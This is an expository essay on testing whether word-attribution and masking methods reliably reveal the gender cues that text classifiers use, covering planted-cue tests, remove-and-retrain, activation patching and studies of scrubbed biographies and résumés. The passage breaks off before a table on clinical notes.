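If an attribution method listed "nurse", "husband" and "ballet" as the most feminine words in a set of biographies, the list would look plausible whether or not the classifier used "nurse". Simple word counts would give much the same list. Readers may also reject a correct list because it looks implausible. In *Bias Aware AI*, Saran and George applied LIME to a BERT gender classifier and got mostly stopwords, which look like noise, but the classifier may have used them.

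An attribution method can match human judgment better than another yet identify less influential words, as *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows with film reviews. People had marked the passages that showed whether each review was positive or negative. A BERT-based classifier's attention weights matched these passages better than LIME's scores did (0.42 against 0.28, with random scores at 0.26). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more than removing those with the highest attention weights.

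### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues solved the problem of not knowing the right answer by creating the cue themselves. They used film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. To each dataset they added 20% more examples, made by inserting artificial tokens into ordinary texts and setting the label according to those tokens. They tested three kinds of cue:

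- Single token: one artificial token means label 0, another means label 1.
- Token in context: these tokens determine the label only if a third artificial token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They then checked that the classifier used the cue. BERT models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with planted cues, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

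The score is precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, counting one token for the single-token cue and two for the others. These are averages over the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
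| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, so a method's performance on one kind of model is a poor guide to its performance on another. Single-token cues were also too easy a test, since LIME found nearly all of them in BERT but missed about a quarter of the tokens in two-token cues.

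LIME's results also depended on its settings. The table shows LIME with 3,000 altered copies of each text, in which an "unknown word" token replaces the removed words. Using the mask token instead lowered its precision on the context cue in film-review sentences from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning never used the mask token.

The gradient norm's near-perfect record on BERT is encouraging, but a planted cue decides the label alone, while a word like "support" only slightly shifts a gender classifier's prediction. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, add that a model may behave quite differently on texts with planted cues than on ordinary ones. The test therefore measures whether a method can find a decisive word, but not whether it ranks many weak cues correctly.

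### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that need no planted cue. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability a classifier gives its predicted class $j$ for text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens an attribution method ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the tokens ranked most important are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. If a classifier gives a biography a 0.95 probability of "female", 0.60 without "she", "her" and "husband", and 0.90 with only those three words, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. DeYoung and colleagues average each score over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, to avoid choosing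 just one.

On five tasks with BERT-based classifiers, LIME's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. Gradients scored 0.06 to 0.18, attention 0.04 to 0.13 and random rankings 0.03 to 0.08. Attention was barely better than random on two tasks. But comprehensiveness, like other deletion-based tests, favours methods such as LIME.

Both scores come from running an existing classifier on text with words removed, so the out-of-distribution problem affects them too, especially sufficiency. On one reading-comprehension task, LIME's sufficiency was −0.08, meaning the classifier was more confident with only the selected words than with the whole text. That may reflect overconfidence on fragments rather than a good selection.

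Attribution scores are also harder to compare when a gender classifier leans towards one answer. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text a 0.69 probability of "male". Removing every word from a letter it labels male with a probability of 0.90 lowers that probability by only 0.21, while doing the same to a letter it labels female with equal confidence lowers it by 0.59. The same attribution method would then seem better at explaining letters about women. Reporting the scores separately for each predicted gender, next to those of a random ranking, would reveal this.

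### Removing words and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrained models to deal with damaged inputs. Their test, remove-and-retrain, replaces the highest-ranked part of every training and test input with an uninformative value, trains a new model, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. Removal guided by a good ranking should lower accuracy more than random removal does.

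In tests on image classifiers, retraining after removing pixels made a large difference. When a random 90% of pixels were removed, a model trained on intact images from the ImageNet dataset was right 0.5% of the time. A model trained on the damaged images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for a model trained and tested on intact images. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar input, not from lost information. Gradients and integrated gradients seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than random rankings of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image, did much better than random.

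Redundancy can make a faithful ranking fail this test. For example, a classifier might use only "she" and "he" when every biography of a woman contains both "she" and "her" and every biography of a man contains both "he" and "his". A faithful ranking puts "she" or "he" first and gives "her" and "his" a score of zero. If researchers mask the top word in every text and retrain, the new classifier can use "her" and "his" instead, and accuracy stays at 100%. Masking one random word per text would give the same result, so the ranking looks no better than chance even though it describes the original classifier perfectly.

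Madsen and colleagues therefore made the test recursive. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, compute new attributions from it, mask the next 10%, and so on. In the example, the second round would rank "her" and "his" highest, and accuracy would fall sharply once those were masked too. On medical notes about diabetes, gradient-based rankings beat random ones only in the recursive version.

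Their summary score compares two curves. If $p(t)$ is performance after masking a fraction $t$ of the tokens by rank, and $b(t)$ is performance after masking the same fraction at random, the score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\big(b(t)-p(t)\big)\,dt}{\int_0^1\big(b(t)-b(1)\big)\,dt}$$

A ranking that destroys all useful information immediately would score 100%, a random one 0%, and one that is worse than random less than 0%. These are some of the results for RoBERTa:

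| Task | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 26.1% | 18.6% | 32.9% |
| Film reviews | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| Diabetes notes | 57.9% | 53.4% | 26.1% |
| Anaemia notes | 18.2% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Synthetic reading task | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

No method was best on every task, though the estimates for the last three tasks are imprecise. Attention weights in recurrent networks beat random rankings on all eight tasks, which counts against the view that attention is never faithful.

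These results partly conflict with the planted-cue test. In that test, integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline found the single planted token in only 29% of film-review sentences with BERT, but with the same baseline on RoBERTa, they scored highest on both film-review tasks. The two tests used different encoders and different kinds of cue. A planted token determines the label by itself, while the sentiment of a review usually depends on many words. Scrubbed biographies are more like reviews in this respect, so I would not choose the gradient norm for them based only on its planted-cue results.

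When the masked words differ from text to text, masking can leak the label to a retrained classifier. Madsen and colleagues compute attributions for the correct label, so they might mask "ballet" in biographies of women, where it supports the label, and leave it in biographies of men. A retrained classifier could then learn to treat "ballet" as a sign of a man. They argue that this leakage can make an attribution method look less faithful than it is, but never more. Masking the same words in every text avoids it.

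The recursive test requires too much computation for slow methods such as SHAP. It also evaluates a method for a type of model and a task, not for one particular classifier. In later work, Madsen and colleagues removed the need to retrain by using models fine-tuned on masked text, so they could test the model itself. For image models, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the original test has a persistent "blurriness bias" and recommends using the test more cautiously.

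### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues compare four attribution methods on one BERT prediction about a film review that mentions "eastwood". The gradient norm gave that token the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Someone checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have concluded that it did or that it didn't, depending on the method.

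In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence as well. In the planted-cue tests on BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline had identical precision for every dataset and cue. If both rank "nurse" first, the second ranking adds almost no evidence that the classifier relies on that word.

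### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some common methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions. The theorem covers methods that are linear and have the completeness property described earlier for integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

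The question is how the model responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour of interest with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks usually meet this condition.

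Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where both are worst cases over all the models in the class. A coin toss achieves equality.

Two models with one feature each show why. In both, the feature's baseline is 0 and its current value is 1. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 by the time the feature reaches 0.5, then stays flat. Model B's output stays at 0 until the feature reaches 0.8, then rises to 1 as the feature goes from 0.8 to 1. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, but only model B's output responds to small changes near the current value.

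The theorem allows for the worst possible model, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

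The theorem applies only partly to word lists. It covers small changes to embeddings, which vary continuously. But an auditor usually wants to know what happens when a word is present or masked, and a feature with only two values doesn't meet the theorem's first condition. Attribution scores can still mislead in that case, as they did in the earlier example where "she" and "her" were redundant cues.

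Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. For a word, this means masking it in many texts. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that for very simple functions, scores for individual features fail even when there is only one group of correlated features. Scores for whole groups can work, which is a reason to treat interchangeable pronouns as one unit.

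### Tests on real demographic words

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of attribution methods on words that refer to race, gender or religion. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, then swapped the group words in each comment (for example, "female" terms for "male" ones) and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A useful method should give the group words larger scores in comments where the swap has a larger effect.

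Token ablation, or occlusion, worked best for BERT. Gradient-based methods also did well if they summarised each token's scores by their norm. Averaging the scores worked considerably worse, as it had with planted cues. Occlusion has a built-in advantage because it and the swap test both measure the effect of changing the same words.

The gender results come from a model with little gender bias to detect. Swapping gender words changed the default BERT model's output by an average of 0.66 percentage points, compared with 3.17 for race. The researchers supplied the list of group words in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether these methods would find an unknown cue such as "ballet".

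Attributions were much less useful for comparing models. Wang and colleagues ranked the default and debiased models by their average attribution scores for the group words, but no attribution method reliably identified the fairest model. Swapping the group words in a validation set worked better and usually took less computation. A lower attribution score for "wife" in a newer gender classifier is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on the word less than the older one did.

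### Checks before trusting a word list

An auditor of a gender classifier could run four checks, starting with the attribution method and moving on to the words it returns.

1. Train a copy of the classifier on randomly shuffled gender labels and compute its word list. Hooker and colleagues mention this kind of check. If "nurse" ranks as high as before, its position probably doesn't reflect what the real classifier learned about gender.
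2. Plant cues in another copy of the training data, using the same encoder and settings. Include a single word, a pair of words, and a weak cue that matches the recorded gender in perhaps 70% of texts. Swap each cue in test texts to confirm that the classifier uses it, then keep only the attribution methods that rank the cues near the top.
3. Mask the listed words in test texts and measure the change in the real classifier's log-odds, separately for men and women. Do the same with several lists of random words that are about as common. Mask the words both individually and in groups, since one may back up another.
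4. Mask the list in the training and test texts, retrain, and compute a new list. Repeat until masking the new words lowers performance no more than masking random ones. This can expose cues that the original classifier didn't need.

An auditor who can see only a deployed system's outputs can still run the third check, which is the most direct test of that system.

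## What shows that a found cue causes the prediction?

Suppose an auditor masks "ballet" in a biography, and the classifier's answer changes from "female" to "male". The auditor might conclude any of the following:

- "Ballet" changed the prediction for this biography.
- "Ballet" changes the classifier's predictions across a whole corpus of biographies.
- The subject's gender caused the writer to mention ballet.

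Token ablation can support the claims about the single prediction and the corpus, but it cannot support the claim about the writer, because it starts from a finished text.

### One text, many texts, and the writer

The claim about a single biography is the easiest to check. A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same text, so the word's leave-one-out score is enough.

To support a claim about a whole corpus, the auditor averages these scores over all the texts that contain the word. The average applies only to that corpus and that replacement, and it may hide large differences between texts. In *When do Words Matter?*, Wang and Culotta (2018) expect that replacing "shops" with "boutiques" in a flat's description will matter more in "There are plenty of shops nearby" than in a sentence about a ten-minute ride to some shops. They studied human readers, however, estimating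 how much changing one word alters the gender that readers attribute to a sentence's author. Their estimates agreed well with randomised trials on crowdworkers.

Word counts are a poor substitute for this average. In *Wikigender* (2022), "midfielder" was one of the words most predictive of women in a model trained on Wikipedia biographies, although it is more common in men's biographies. The word usually appears alongside "football" and "footballer", which the model treated as strong evidence for a man, and "midfielder" presumably offset some of that evidence. Masking it would then push the prediction towards "male", the opposite of what the counts suggest.

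In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers who observe a correlation inside a model and describe it as a cause. Masking avoids that mistake because it changes the text and shows how the classifier responds. It does not test claims about the writer, because the classifier would react in the same way whatever had led the writer to mention ballet.

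Testing how believing that an applicant is a woman changes what referees write requires another experiment. Researchers could send many referees the same applicant's file, with a man's or a woman's name chosen at random, and compare the letters. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, developed a method for trials like this with text outcomes. A language model suggests how the two groups of texts differ, and people then check the suggestions by labeling texts that the model did not see. No similar experiment is possible for biographies that people write about themselves, because researchers cannot assign the writers' gender at random.

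Some scholars doubt that the question about a person's gender is well defined. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that sex is a category that social practices partly constitute, rather than an isolated trait that produces social effects. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that social categories often may not admit counterfactual manipulation. This objection does not apply to the experiment with referees, because it changes only the name on a file.

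### Necessary and sufficient cues

"This word matters to the prediction" can mean that the prediction would change without the word, or that the word is enough to produce the prediction. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each meaning its own score. Let $c$ be a text similar to the one under study, and $c_{w\to r}$ the same text with $r$ in place of the word $w$. Let $f$ be the classifier's label and $y$ the label to be explained. In slightly simplified notation,

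$$\text{necessity}=P\big(f(c_{w\to r})\neq y \,\mid\, w\in c,\ f(c)=y\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=P\big(f(c_{r\to w})=y \,\mid\, w\notin c,\ f(c)\neq y\big)$$

A word is necessary for a predicted label $y$ to the extent that replacing it changes the label, and sufficient to the extent that putting it into texts with a different label changes their label to $y$. In hate-speech detection, for example, the word "women" should be necessary in "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because most sentences that mention women are harmless.

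Redundancy can make a word that the classifier uses look unnecessary. Take a toy gender classifier that starts at a log-odds of −1 and adds 2 for "she" and 2 for "her":

| Words visible | Log-odds of "female" | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| she, her | 3 | 0.95 | female |
| only one of them | 1 | 0.73 | female |
| neither | −1 | 0.27 | male |

Suppose either of two words is sufficient for a label, and the classifier needs at least one of them. In a text that contains both, masking one word never changes the label, so neither is necessary alone. Counting changed labels one word at a time would miss both words, so the auditor has to mask them together or insert one into texts that have neither.

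The opposite pattern occurs when a word affects the prediction only in combination with other words. If the classifier associates "air" with men only in the phrase "air force", masking "air" there can change the predicted label, but inserting it elsewhere has no effect.

Balkır and colleagues estimate both scores by masking random groups of tokens and filling the gaps with a language model. They trained this model only on harmless text. Otherwise it might fill a gap next to "women" with an insult, and the insult's effect on the prediction would be attributed to "women". This solution is harder to apply to gender, where there is no neutral class. A model trained on men's biographies would tend to replace "she" with "he", which swaps the gender instead of removing it. A model trained on texts already rewritten in gender-neutral language would probably work better.

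### Swapping the explicit gender words

In the best-known intervention on biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from 99,335 test biographies and swapped the other explicit gender words. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of them with a classifier based on word counts, 12.2% with one that averages word vectors, and 4.6% with a recurrent network.

Many of the changes followed stereotypes. The word-count classifier correctly identified the occupations of some female rappers and surgeons only after the swap to masculine words. Before the swap, it had labelled 14.7% of these rappers as models, and it had labelled 4.8% of these surgeons as professors and 3.8% as physicians.

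The experiment is good evidence that the edits caused these changes, but not that pronouns and titles alone did, because some predictions may have changed when the names were removed. Running the classifiers on biographies with the names removed but no words swapped would separate the two effects.

De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that the swap shows only which occupation the classifier would predict if the biography had used the other gender's words. It doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the subject had been of the other gender, because that person's biography might also differ in other ways that correlate with gender. Swapping can also produce unusual text. "Husband" was not on their list, so "her husband" becomes "his husband", which is rarer in biographies of men than "his wife".

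A small effect from swapping therefore doesn't show that a classifier treats men and women alike. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, tested this on BERT and ALBERT, a related encoder, trained to predict occupation. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labelled correctly. They did this first on the original biographies, then by comparing a feminine and a masculine version of every biography. For nearly all occupations, the gap from swapping was closer to zero than the gap on the original biographies, and for a few, such as DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs.

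They also built a case where the right answer was known, by setting a word-count classifier's weights for all the listed gender words to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect, but most occupations still had a gap between real men and real women. Swap tests miss implicit cues because they hold those words constant.

### Tracing the signal with activation patching

Changing a word shows that it affects the output, but not where inside the model the effect arises. Activation patching can narrow this down. It copies part of the model's internal state from one text's run into another's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which for a gender classifier would go as follows:

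1. Choose two texts that differ only in the feature of interest, such as "She is a surgeon in Leeds" and the same sentence with "He".
2. Run the "He" text and save the model's internal vectors.
3. Run the "She" text, but overwrite one vector, say the one at "surgeon" after the third layer, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the gender score moves towards that of the "He" text.
5. Repeat for the other positions, layers and attention heads.

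The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the patch changes only what differs between the two runs. Setting a vector to zero would also erase information about surgery and Leeds.

The direction of copying determines what the test shows. If the second text has a mask token instead of "She", copying a vector from the intact run into the masked one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the prediction. Copying from the masked run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. When two attention heads each pass on the pronoun, restoring either one brings back the prediction, but disabling only one may not change it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this for a simplified model and shows that, without further assumptions, neither result limits what the other can be. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads, which take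 over when another head fails. In one study, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original head revealed only about 30% of its contribution.

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, applied patching to search engines. A dense retrieval model turns a query and a document into vectors and scores relevance by their dot product. They used 118 gender-neutral queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document. Each document had male, female and neutral versions. They tested five encoders, three built on DistilBERT, one on BERT and one on the smaller MiniLM. Gendered versions tended to score lower than neutral ones, and female versions mostly scored lower than male ones.

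For each pair of versions, let $X_i$ be the one with the lower score $s$ and $X_j$ the one with the higher score. The effect of a patch is

$$\mathrm{PE}=\frac{s(X_i^{\text{patched}})-s(X_i)}{\sqrt{1+\big(s(X_j)-s(X_i)\big)^2}}$$

The denominator stops pairs with almost equal scores from producing huge values. It also means the result is not the share of the gap that the patch closes. A patch that completely closes a gap of 0.5 scores only 0.45.

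Patching had an effect at the gendered words even before the first layer, so the signal enters the model with their embeddings. In later layers, the location of the effect depended on how the model forms its document vector. In a DistilBERT model that uses the [CLS] vector, the effect faded at the gendered words and grew at [CLS], which suggests that attention moved the information there. In a DistilBERT model that averages all the token vectors, the effect stayed at the gendered words.

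The team then used path patching, a variant that isolates the route from one component to another. In the DistilBERT models, a few heads in the last two of the six layers carried the signal to the output. These were heads 1, 5 and 10 in layer 4 and heads 3 and 11 in layer 5, counting layers and heads from zero. The two heads in layer 5 had the strongest effects. BERT showed a similar pattern in its last two layers, while in MiniLM the effect was weaker and spread over more heads.

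To confirm the result, the researchers ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over the dataset. This narrowed the score gaps in all three comparisons, most clearly between male and female versions, though they show the reduction only in plots and give no overall number. Ablation did not narrow the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions. In those cases, the neutral word often appeared in the query too, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". Replacing "partner" with a gendered word changes the document's gender and also removes a match with the query, and the same heads respond to both changes. When the researchers excluded such documents, ablation had a more even effect.

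These experiments used explicit gender words, which are easy to exchange one for one. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched between 1,034 pairs of prompts written in styles associated with women and with men, and found the largest effects in the first eight of a language model's 28 layers. A probe also detected the style best from an early layer. But patching can change the output for reasons that aren't specific to gender, so it needs controls. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of demographic identity in a language model, repeated its patches with vectors from other, randomly chosen identities and with a shuffled copy of the original vector. If these controls change the output as much as the real patch does, the effect is not specific to the identity being tested.

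Patching only one direction within a vector can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a direction can appear to carry a concept when it actually combines two parts, one that differs between the two texts but does not affect the output, and another that affects the output but does not normally distinguish the texts. I think patching is best treated as a supplement when choosing words to mask. It can show that a model passes gender information through certain heads, but an auditor still has to change the words themselves to decide which ones to mask.

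### When a word stands for a specialty

If a classifier uses "surgery" to predict that a biography is about a man, masking the word will confirm this. The classifier may use the word simply because more surgeons are men. Specialty is then a confounder, because it is related to both gender and vocabulary and so produces a correlation between them even if male and female surgeons write in exactly the same way. *Academic Orthopaedics As a Driver of Gender Diversity in the Orthopaedic Workforce* cites 2017 figures showing that women made up 39% of internal medicine faculty in the United States, 24.5% in general surgery and 19% in orthopaedic surgery.

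Balancing a dataset by occupation, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, can still leave women and men in different specialties within an occupation. *Exploring gender disparities in academic orthopaedic surgery faculty* counted 148 women and 417 men in paediatric orthopaedics, but 24 women and 624 men in adult reconstruction. Suppose every paediatric orthopaedic surgeon's biography mentioned children and no other orthopaedic surgeon's did. "Children" would then appear in 28% of the women's biographies and 11% of the men's, even if women and men described the same job in the same way. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that specialisation within occupations might explain the signal left in their balanced sample.

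Researchers can reduce confounding by matching individual texts instead of balancing whole occupations, as Parasurama and Sedoc did with résumés of similar experience, education and skills. They can also study a single setting, as Alexander and colleagues did with recommendation letters for applicants to one anaesthesiology residency programme. Differences between specialties therefore cannot explain much of that study's result, but differences in applicants' earlier careers could still explain much of it. The study's masculine words included "military" and "combat", which may only indicate who had served.

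Another check is to measure how well the subject matter alone predicts the label. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) did this for authorship. Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the title and abstract of each of 34 research papers and asked who works on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors in 53% of cases. Recognising authors from the full text worked better, but much of that success could have come from the topic. For gender, the same check would use a classifier that gets only the occupation, specialty and years of experience. If a classifier given the full text scores no higher, there is little evidence of gendered wording beyond those facts.

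How strictly to match depends on the purpose. Applicants for the same job tend to have similar backgrounds, so a matched sample better shows what a recruiter's software could infer about them. For assessing privacy risk, it is better not to match on specialty, because a stranger can use it to infer gender as easily as any other cue.

### Controls for a masking experiment

A masking experiment can support a claim about a corpus if the researchers rule out some simpler explanations. These controls are the most important ones:

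1. Choose the words on separate data. With thousands of candidate words, some will correlate with gender by luck, and the same texts that suggested a word will then seem to confirm it. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, add that when researchers discover a measure and test it on the same texts, each text's result comes to depend on the others. They recommend splitting the sample. Alexander and colleagues trained and tested on separate letters, but chose their SHAP words for DistilBERT and RoBERTa using the full set, which includes the test letters. This may have made those words look more important than they are.

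2. Mask random words of similar frequency, to allow for the damage that any masking does. Researchers should draw many random lists of the same length, ideally with the same mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the flagged list lowers the score more than each of 19 random lists, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. This comparison would help with small counts too. Alexander and colleagues found that masking "leadership" changed the prediction from male to female about 9 times and from female to male 3 times, and they took this as a sign that the word strongly suggests a man. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in about 15% of sets of 12 tosses, and "leadership" was one of the most uneven words on a longer list.

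3. Train with several random seeds. Fine-tuning the same encoder on the same texts can produce classifiers that rely on different words. In a test on toxic comments, Chen, Ji and Evans measured how much swapping gender words changed the share of toxic comments that BERT detected. The result was 2.33 ± 1.06 percentage points over five runs, so a single run could have suggested an effect half or one and a half times as large. Researchers should repeat the random-word control for each seed as well.

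4. Use natural replacements. Neutral wording avoids unfamiliar mask tokens and broken sentences but may bring in a cue of its own, so it is worth trying two or three replacements and reading a sample of the results. If a word matters only when a mask token replaces it, the token is the more likely cause.

5. Run both a fixed-classifier test and a retrained-classifier test. If both scores fall by more than they do with random words, the words held information that the rest of the text doesn't fully replace. A retrained classifier that does clearly worse than the old one on the same masked texts points to a problem in training, because the old classifier has already shown that the information is there.

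## How much gender signal is left after the flagged words are masked?

Researchers have removed gendered words from biographies, résumés, clinical notes and recommendation letters, but a short word list did not completely hide the person's gender in any of them. Some new classifiers did nearly as well on the remaining text as on the original, while others did only slightly better than guessing. Differences in the texts and in how the researchers ran their tests both contribute to this variation.

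### Biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network predicted gender with 68.2% accuracy on a balanced sample of scrubbed biographies, where chance is 50%. Their logistic regression, which used only the words in each biography and not their order, reached 65.5%. Most of the network's signal therefore seems to come from word choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted how strongly every word in the vocabulary correlated with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

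They don't report how well the same classifiers did before scrubbing, so the size of the drop is unknown, though it must have been large. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of model-written stories in several languages, has a better design in this respect because it tests its gender probe on the full stories, to check that the probe works, before deleting the names and gendered terms.

For a doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) trained RoBERTa, a modern encoder, to predict gender from about 400,000 biographies in the same dataset. Jourdan then replaced every first name found on a published list with "Sam", used a dictionary to replace other explicit gender words, and trained a new RoBERTa classifier on the result. Accuracy fell from 99% to 90%.

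That is far above 68.2%, and several differences between the studies could contribute:

- Jourdan didn't balance the biographies by occupation, so occupation could serve as a cue. This can't be the whole explanation, because predicting gender from occupation alone gives an accuracy of only 62%.
- RoBERTa had the benefit of pretraining and of about 280,000 training biographies, almost seven times the 42,000 that De-Arteaga and colleagues used.
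- More first names may have remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues knew each subject's first name from the opening line and deleted it, while a general list of names probably misses some uncommon and foreign ones.

The last possibility would be easy to check by searching the edited biographies for their subjects' first names. If many names remained, part of the 90% would come from incomplete editing rather than implicit cues.

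Jourdan also trained a small network to predict gender from the [CLS] vectors of a RoBERTa occupation classifier. Its accuracy was 96% when the classifier was trained on the original biographies and 79.8% when it was trained on the gender-neutral ones, while accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 86.4% to 86%. An employer who kept only the vectors from the gender-neutral biographies would therefore reveal less about gender than one who kept the edited texts, although 79.8% is still well above the 62% that occupation explains. Orgad and colleagues predicted gender with only 68.8% accuracy from their scrubbed data, but they used a linear probe and balanced the genders within each occupation.

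### Résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc went much further in removing words. They started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, who had reported their gender. They paired each man's résumé with a woman's that listed the same type of degree and field of study, differed by no more than two years of experience, and had similar skills, job titles and other job-related keywords. This left 348,000 résumés.

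The first classifier was a simple logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. On the matched résumés, its AUROC was 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and web links lowered it to 0.78, and removing a list of gendered words such as "waitress" and "fraternity" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies made no further difference.

They then trained BigBird, an encoder designed for long documents, on the résumés with all of this removed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82. The better classifier more than made up for the loss of the gendered words and hobbies, so any estimate of the remaining signal depends heavily on the classifier used.

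Next, they used SHAP to rank the features that BigBird relied on and removed more and more of them from the test résumés:

| Top features removed | AUROC | AUROC among applicants for the same job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

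Removing the top 100 features made almost no difference, evidently because other words made up for nearly all of the loss. The removed features included some obvious words ("his", "brother", "actress", "mom" and "lady") that had survived the earlier steps because they were not on the list of gendered words. They also included "wellesley", the name of a women's college, and Greek letters such as "psi" and "zeta", which probably come from the names of fraternities and sororities.

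The 0.54 at the bottom of the table shows only that the original classifier could no longer infer gender. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after removing the features, and a new classifier might have found other cues. Part of the fall may also reflect damage to the texts, and the test has no control in which randomly chosen features were removed.

The researchers also asked what removing these words would cost an employer. They trained another BigBird model to predict from a résumé and a short description of the job whether the applicant would get a callback, and ran it on the same reduced test résumés. Its performance did not suffer until the gender classifier's AUROC had fallen to about 0.70, which corresponds to removing somewhat more than 10,000 features. After that it got worse, and by the time gender was nearly impossible to predict, the screening model was useless. (Their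 conclusion attributes this to the experiment with 5,000 features removed, but the gender AUROC there was still 0.76, so they presumably mean the one with 40,000.)

This trade-off applies to two existing models that the researchers did not retrain on the reduced résumés. If an employer retrained the screening model, it might stay useful with more words masked. But someone who retrained the gender classifier might also recover gender from résumés that look safe in this experiment. Finding out whether any amount of masking hides gender and keeps the résumé useful would require retraining both models.

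### Clinical notes

In medicine, some of the words that reveal a patient's gender are also medically important. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, studied two collections of notes. The smaller one, n2c2, has about 1,300 documents with no recorded gender, so the researchers generated the labels themselves. They deleted 20 words chosen by hand, though their appendix lists only 18, in pairs such as "she" and "he" or "lady" and "gentleman". These are the resulting MCC scores for BERT and for Clinical BERT, a version with further pretraining on clinical notes:

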